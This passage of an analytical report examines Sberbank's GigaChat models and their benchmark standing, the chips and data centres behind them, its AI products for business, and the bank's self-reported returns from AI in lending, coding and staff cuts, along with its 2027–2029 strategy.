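Even on MERA, GigaChat's lead did not last. In March 2025 Sber announced that GigaChat 2 Max ranked first, according to Lokmat Times' *Sber presents new neural network GigaChat 2.0* (2025). Three months later, *GigaChat Family* reported that it scored 0.670, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.682), DeepSeek V3 (0.677) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.675). People scored 0.852. Sber claimed first place again for GigaChat 3 that November, but MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) ranks the improved version 22nd, with a score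 of 0.712.

GigaChat 3.5 Ultra then scored lower on MERA than GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, although it did better on 13 of the 15 measures on its model card. Sber had evidently begun to give more weight to programming and tool use than to the kinds of questions in MERA.

Outside assessments of the earlier models were unfavorable. Dubow (2025) argued in The Moscow Times that Russian models lagged behind American ones even in Russian. In *Import AI 417* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, expected GigaChat to struggle "in the commoditized small open-weight model arena". The results in *GigaChat Family* partly support both views. GigaChat-A3B solved only 33–38% of the problems in a standard programming test, against 85% for a similar Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But it answered 68% of factual questions in a Russian test, compared with 37% for Qwen.

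Sber has also compared two small models, its own GigaChat 3.1 Lightning and Yandex's YandexGPT 5 Lite. On a test that compares models' answers to difficult questions, Sber's model scored 46.7 and Yandex's 17.9, according to Sber's figures as republished by the hosting company FriendliAI. A Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had the highest score of the small models compared, at 61.5. These results are little evidence of how good the larger models that Yandex offers its customers are.

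### Chips and data centres

Training and running such models requires chips that Russia cannot buy openly. Sber's publicly described supercomputers contain about 1,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips and 700 of the newer A100. In 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling the A100 and its successor, the H100, to Russia without a licence.

These machines are too slow to account for GigaChat's recent progress. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so GigaChat 4 should have needed about 1.5 times as much, or a little over 4 million chip-hours. That would take three months on about 1,900 chips of the type DeepSeek used, a version of the H100 made for China. Sber's 700 A100s would have taken about a year and a half, but GigaChat 4 came out less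 than five months after GigaChat 3.5.

Sber's number format also suggests newer hardware. It trained GigaChat 3.5 entirely in FP8, which saves memory and time by storing each number in eight bits. The H100 has circuits for FP8 arithmetic that the A100 lacks. Sber has also demonstrated GigaChat 4 37B on an H100. It has therefore had access to advanced chips despite the sanctions, either in Russia or through rented computers abroad. Its model cards do not give the number of chips or their location.

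Sber may be limited more by running its models for many users than by training them. One copy of GigaChat 4 in FP8 needs 16 H100s with a combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. A copy can serve several people at once, but a popular chatbot needs many copies. Sber seems to have designed its recent models with this in mind. GigaChat 3.5 was about 40% smaller than its predecessor and used roughly a quarter of the memory for each token of stored text. Sber also plans to send simple requests in the GigaChat assistant to the 37-billion-parameter model and keep the flagship for difficult ones, according to В городе N's *Сбер выпустил самую быструю и эффективную модель линейки GigaChat* (2026). Gref's plan to build data centres faster and perhaps buy cloud companies would add capacity, but Sber would still have to obtain chips for the new data centres.

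### Customers outside the bank

GigaChat is free for ordinary users. Sber also offers Kandinsky, a family of models that generate images and video. According to IT Brief UK, Sber promotes GigaChat to businesses for reading contracts, technical regulations and reports. Sber recommends the smaller GigaChat 4 model for answering routine customer questions, sorting requests and extracting data from documents.

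Andrey Belevtsev, Sberbank's head of technology, said in a statement published by Mid-East.info that the bank gives away its models' weights because it wants to become "an open foundation for innovation nationwide". The licences also suggest a commercial motive. Any company may use the flagship for free, but it needs 16 H100s, which few Russian companies have. The 37-billion-parameter model needs only one or two graphics chips, but its free licence excludes commercial use. Businesses will instead get access to it through Evolution Foundation Models, a catalogue run by Cloud.ru. Cloud.ru was formerly SberCloud, which Sber said it had sold in 2022.

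The public weights have attracted little interest on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, which showed 1,308 downloads in a month for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra and 195 for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra. These counts leave out people who use GigaChat through Sber's own services, and few people could run models of that size. US sanctions also discourage foreign users, since Americans have to check whether they can legally use a sanctioned bank's software.

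In November 2026 Sberbank said it would use AI to create new sources of income, according to Vedomosti. Its first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, expects AI agents to take part regularly in business deals soon. Sber will have to compete for this work with Chinese models that Russian companies can download for free. In Sber's own tests, GigaChat 4 37B clearly outscores Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen 3.6 in general skills (80.7 points against 62.2) but is about equal in programming, science and work as an agent. Customers may therefore be paying Sber mainly for good Russian, local support and scarce computing power.

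## What does AI cost and earn inside the bank?

Gref says AI has earned Sberbank about 1.5 trillion roubles ($18 billion) in three years, two and a half times what the bank planned to spend on it. Most of that money appears to come from older kinds of AI, such as credit scoring, while nearly all the spending goes on generative AI (models that produce text, code, images or speech). Gref admits that generative AI does not yet pay for itself, and he expects AI's overall returns to worsen in 2027–2029. All these figures come from the bank itself.

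### Lending

Sberbank relies on AI most heavily in lending. A credit-scoring model learns from past loans which kinds of borrower failed to repay, then estimates the risk that a new applicant will default. The bank can then refuse the loan or charge an interest rate that covers the risk.

In September 2016, Gref said computers already made about half of the decisions people had made five years earlier, according to The Moscow Times. He has since set several targets. The later ones are reported in Interfax's *Sberbank wants to boost share of lending based on AI decisions* and Cyprus Mail (2024), and the latest results in Interfax's *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026).

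| Date set | Target | What is known of the result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | AI makes 80% of all decisions by about 2021 | No comparable figure, but people still had a part in 40% of loans in November 2023 |
| November 2023 | 85% of loans issued without people, later 100% | AI made 99.9% of decisions about individuals and 75% about companies by February 2026 |
| March 2024 | AI decides 60% of corporate loans by the end of 2024, up from 40% | 75% by February 2026 |

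The 75% figure excludes two corporate products, which Gref did not name. In 2023 he had made an exception for project finance, which means lending to a single large venture such as a factory. A model has few similar loans to learn from, and one mistake can be very expensive. For other companies, the bank now decides in five to seven minutes on average.

Gref also said in February 2026 that losses on loans were 60% lower than when people made the decisions. This comparison could overstate AI's benefit if people now handle mainly the complicated loans, which may go bad more often whoever approves them.

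The bank also uses AI to sell loans. Gref said in Interfax's *Sberbank expects to make 550 bln rubles from implementing AI solutions* (2025) that an AI assistant writes loan offers and that 96% of corporate borrowers had received a personal one, but he did not say how many accepted.

### Security, office work and coding

Gref told the same audience that AI assistants process more than 500 billion "cyber security incidents" a day, ten times as many as four years earlier. That is about 5,000 per retail client, so he was probably counting routine events in the bank's computer systems, most of them harmless.

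By early 2024 Sberbank had more than 200 AI models for tasks such as compiling client profiles, planning and keeping records, according to TASS's *Financial effect from AI use over $3.8 bln in Sber last year* (2024). By December 2025 it had hundreds of AI assistants in its main processes and was developing over a thousand more. Taras Skvortsov, the chief financial officer, said the bank was investing in customer service, among other areas. In September 2026 more than 200 employees were trying out Markus, a system of AI agents for marketing, according to Коммерсантъ.

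Sberbank has gone further with AI in programming. In June 2026 CNews reported that the bank's programmers were using agents more often than chat assistants, which answer one question at a time. According to В городе N, Kirill Menshov, the head of technology, said in July that some teams were working ten times faster and that the bank planned 7 million changes to its systems in 2026. By October more than half of the development teams had moved to what CNews calls "generative development".

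The gain across the whole bank is much smaller than tenfold. The weekly Аргументы и факты (2026) reports that AI agents have raised the volume of development by 70%. Assuming teams of equal size, that increase would result if about 8% of them became ten times as productive and the rest did not change, or if half of them produced 2.4 times as much as before and the rest did not change. More code is also not always more useful, and Sber could raise the volume by building things that it would not previously have thought worth the effort.

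### Staff cuts

Gref has long predicted that AI would shrink the workforce. In 2016 he expected tens of thousands of people to lose their jobs. In 2018 he said AI had reduced middle management by 70%, but that most of those managers had retrained and stayed at the bank, according to banks.am's *Introduction of AI reduces Sberbank’s middle management staff by 70%* (2018).

At an AI conference in November 2025, Vladimir Putin asked Gref whether Sberbank would invest in satellites. Gref answered that AI, "an extremely expensive toy", left little money for anything else. When Putin suggested using AI to cut unnecessary costs, Gref said the bank was already doing so. He said it had used several AI agents working together to identify inefficient staff, and by 1 January would finish cutting 20% of the employees it had analysed. Putin replied, "There are no inefficient employees, only employees you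 have managed poorly" (The Moscow Times, 2025).

Particle.news' *Sber to Cut Nearly 20% of Staff by Jan. 1* (2025), a summary of other outlets' reports, adds that the AI proposed closing projects it rated as ineffective and cutting the jobs attached to them. The cuts fell on the central office and product teams. Gref said that human experts had reviewed the AI's assessments and found them more than 80% accurate. The experts may therefore have disagreed with almost one in five, a high rate for decisions about people's jobs.

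In February 2026 Gref told a congress of public officials, "We reduced 20% of our staff last year, 20% of engineers." He said the cuts were a shock inside the company and that the bank had paused them, according to www1.ru (2026).

Gref's 20% probably refers to the central office, which is how www1.ru describes the original plan. It cannot refer to the whole group, whose workforce fell by only 4.4%, from 308,092 at the end of 2024 to 294,578 at the end of September 2025. The group still had more employees than the 286,000 it reported for 2020, though it had acquired other businesses since then.

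These job losses are weak evidence that AI can do the work of the people who left. Sberbank used AI to help choose which projects to close, and a company can close a project without automating the work.

### The announced figures

The "AI effect" is Sber's own estimate of the money it gains from AI through extra income, lower costs and avoided losses. TASS's *Sber plans to earn $5.7 bln with AI use in 2025* (2025) reports Gref's figures for 2024 and his targets for 2025. Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025) reports the recent spending he gave, and its *Investments in Artificial Intelligence provide threefold payback* contains an earlier figure from him.

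| Year | AI effect, billion roubles | Part from generative AI | AI spending, billion roubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | Up to 450 for both years | Not announced | Not announced |
| 2023 | Over 350 | Not announced | About $1 billion, or roughly 90 |
| 2024 | 440 | 10 | Just over 100 |
| 2025 | 450 (expected) | 50 (target) | 150 |
| 2026 | 550 (expected) | Not announced | 350 (planned) |

At the investor day on 12 November 2026, Gref put AI's effect over the past three years at about 1.5 trillion roubles, according to ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк за три года заработал 1,5 триллиона рублей на ИИ, заявил Греф* (2026). The yearly figures add up to 1.44 trillion for 2024–2026 but only about 1.24 trillion for 2023–2025, so his total seems to include all of 2026, although he spoke seven weeks before the year ended.

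Spending for 2024–2026 adds up to the 600 billion roubles in the previous strategy. In December 2025, Skvortsov described the 600 billion as the amount for three years starting with 2026, but Gref's version matches the yearly figures.

At the same investor day, Gref said that generative AI was not yet paying for itself at Sber or at any other company that develops it. The earlier figures support his claim about Sber. He had said in 2025 that practically all the AI investment was going to generative AI. On that basis, generative AI earned about 10 kopecks for every rouble spent in 2024 and was due to earn 33 in 2025. It was on course to do so, as it brought in almost 30 billion roubles in the first half of the year, according to www1.ru's *Sber Earned 30 Billion Rubles from Implementing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

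The effect of older AI was 430 billion roubles in 2024 and, if the bank met its targets exactly, 400 billion in 2025. If that effect stayed at 400 billion in 2026, generative AI would have to bring in 150 billion to reach the forecast, or 43 kopecks per rouble spent. These ratios somewhat understate the return, because models trained and equipment bought in one year can bring benefits in later years. Skvortsov likewise argues that the bank has to invest first and benefit later.

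Gref has already had to revise his expectations. In December 2024 he forecast that generative AI would come close to breaking even in 2025 and start making money for the bank in 2026–2027. In 2025 its expected effect was only a third of the spending.

### Why 2.5 is not a rate of return

The benefit of 1.5 trillion roubles is 2.5 times the cost of 600 billion. Gref made a similar comparison in 2023, saying that Sberbank invested about $1 billion a year in AI and got about $3 billion back. But most of the 600 billion was spent on generative AI, while most of the benefit came from older models. By 2023 the bank had been investing heavily in AI for 12 or 13 years, so it had paid for much of that older technology before the three years in question.

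The 600 billion was a plan, and more than half of it was for 2026. The 1.5 trillion is an estimate of how much worse the bank would have done without AI. Nobody can observe that outcome, so the estimate depends on Sber's assumptions.

Suppose a bank uses its newest AI model to approve 1 billion roubles of loans a year and loses 20 million to borrowers who don't repay. The model's value depends on what the bank would otherwise have used to approve the loans.

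| Alternative to the newest model | Losses with the alternative | AI effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers deciding by hand | 50 million | 30 million |
| A simple statistical formula | 25 million | 5 million |
| Last year's AI model | 21 million | 1 million |

The loans and the actual losses are the same in every row, but the largest AI effect is 30 times the smallest. If the newest model cost 3 million roubles, then compared with loan officers it would have earned ten times its cost, but the bank would have been 2 million roubles better off keeping last year's model. A bank deciding whether to spend more on AI needs to compare the new model with what it already has.

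If the bank doubled its lending, the AI effect would double from 30 million to 60 million even though the model had not improved. The effect also depends on the economy. If a recession caused the loan officers' losses of 50 million, and they would have lost only 30 million this year, the AI effect would fall to 10 million. Sberbank's own lending is exposed to such swings, and Skvortsov has named high interest rates as a cause of rising corporate bad debt, according to a report carried by Euronext.

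Gref's claim that losses are 60% lower with AI than with people suggests that Sber may use a baseline like the one in the first row. A more reliable method would be to let the older model decide a random share of applications and compare the losses. Sber may well run such tests, but it does not appear to have published their results or a method for calculating the AI effect, and there is no sign of an outside audit.

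In March 2024 Sberbank forecast about 800 billion roubles of profit from AI in 2024–2026, a little over half of what Gref now claims. That averages about 267 billion a year, less than the effect of more than 350 billion that the bank had just reported for 2023. Either the bank was being very cautious or it was measuring profit from AI more narrowly than it measures the AI effect.

The total is large but possible. The 550 billion roubles expected for 2026 equals about 27% of the bank's annualised January–September net profit. Other organisations are more guarded. Viktor Tarnavsky, AI director at the smaller T-Bank, put the effect on its operations at tens of billions of roubles a year and said the long-term effects were much greater (Ференец, 2025). The central bank's slides, which cite company surveys, describe AI's current effect on productivity as fairly modest, though firms expect more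 within three years (Банк России, 2026).

Not everyone at Sber is as confident as Gref. Veronika Vasilyeva, who leads its operations consulting, told IT directors in 2026 that companies' use of AI was growing faster than its confirmed economic effect. In November 2025 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko urged T-Bank's head to learn to measure the results of AI in money, because otherwise it was "impossible to choose".

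### The strategy for 2027–2029

Sber's new strategy lowers its return-on-equity target to at least 21% a year, from 22% in the 2024–2026 strategy. The bank still plans to pay out half its profit in dividends and keep its capital ratio at 13.3% or more. Gref said Sber had met all the financial targets of the previous strategy, according to Vedomosti.

Коммерсантъ notes that the new strategy gives no figure for AI investment. Gref expects to spend more, including on data centres, and said that the benefits would not grow as fast as the costs. Investors can therefore expect returns on AI to worsen, but without a figure they will find it harder to judge by how much.

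The bank's cost-to-income ratio (operating costs as a share of operating income) should stay between 32% and 35%, according to В городе N's *В день своего 185-летия Сбер представил новую Стратегию 2029* (2026). Sber expects generative AI to slow the growth of ordinary costs, though the technology requires large investments. It also hopes for new income from more personalised financial products and from selling generative AI to other companies.

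If AI saves as much as Sber hopes, the ratio should eventually improve, and unlike the AI effect, the ratio comes from the bank's accounts. But it also depends on income, so it might not improve even if AI saves a lot of money. Sber expects pressure on its income, with economic growth of about 1.5% a year, narrower interest margins and fee income that grows no faster than inflation.

Sber earned a 24% return on its capital in January–September 2026, three percentage points above the new minimum of 21%. On the bank's present capital, that difference is worth about 255 billion roubles of profit a year. Sber could therefore spend much more on AI, earn little from it at first and still meet the target, unless bad loans or lower interest income used up the margin. Because of those risks, Olga Naidenova, an analyst at the bank Sinara, considers 21% fairly ambitious. Pavel Zholobov of the rating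 agency NRA sees it as a cautious planning figure.

Gref responds to doubts about the cost by arguing that spending too little would be more expensive. According to Lenta.ru, he attributed this view to the president of Google and added, "We have the same feeling." He also said that Sber could not carry out its strategy without the investment.

The comparison with Google is weak. Google can spread the cost of a model over customers around the world, while sanctions confine Sber largely to Russia. Sber would lose something if its competitors had much better AI, but it could also use other developers' models. The argument also sets no limit on spending, since a bank could use it to defend 350 billion roubles a year or twice that. Gref defended the ecosystem similarly in 2020, saying that its benefits could not always be measured.

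He said at the investor day that Sber did not regard neural networks as magic and would calmly give up AI if it had to, but the strategy barely indicates what would lead him to do so.

### What Gref would let AI decide

In 2023 Putin asked Gref whether AI might one day take over his job. Gref hoped he would not live to see it, but thought that "everything is moving in that direction", according to Interfax. In February 2026 he said that, as far as he could see, AI would be able to run every function in banking on its own within five years. "We are moving toward eliminating people from all processes," he added.

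By September Gref sounded more cautious, saying that the future of AI lay in rationally complementing people, not replacing their reason, according to ПРАЙМ. The following month, *Греф анонсировал технологический прорыв Сбербанка в 2027 году* (Карпенко, 2026) reported that he had compared AI's present stage to childhood. His September and February views are compatible if he meant that AI should run the routine work while people decide what the bank is for, but in February he made no exception for such decisions.

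Sberbank's use of AI gives a better idea of how far Gref trusts it. AI decides almost every retail loan, where each mistake is small and the bank soon learns which borrowers have stopped paying. People are still involved in a quarter of decisions about companies, and the bank had experts check the AI's assessments of projects and staff.

In 2025 Menshov said that agents could do better than people if they had relevant and correctly ranked data, and that the bank would have to rebuild how it organises its knowledge to supply that data.
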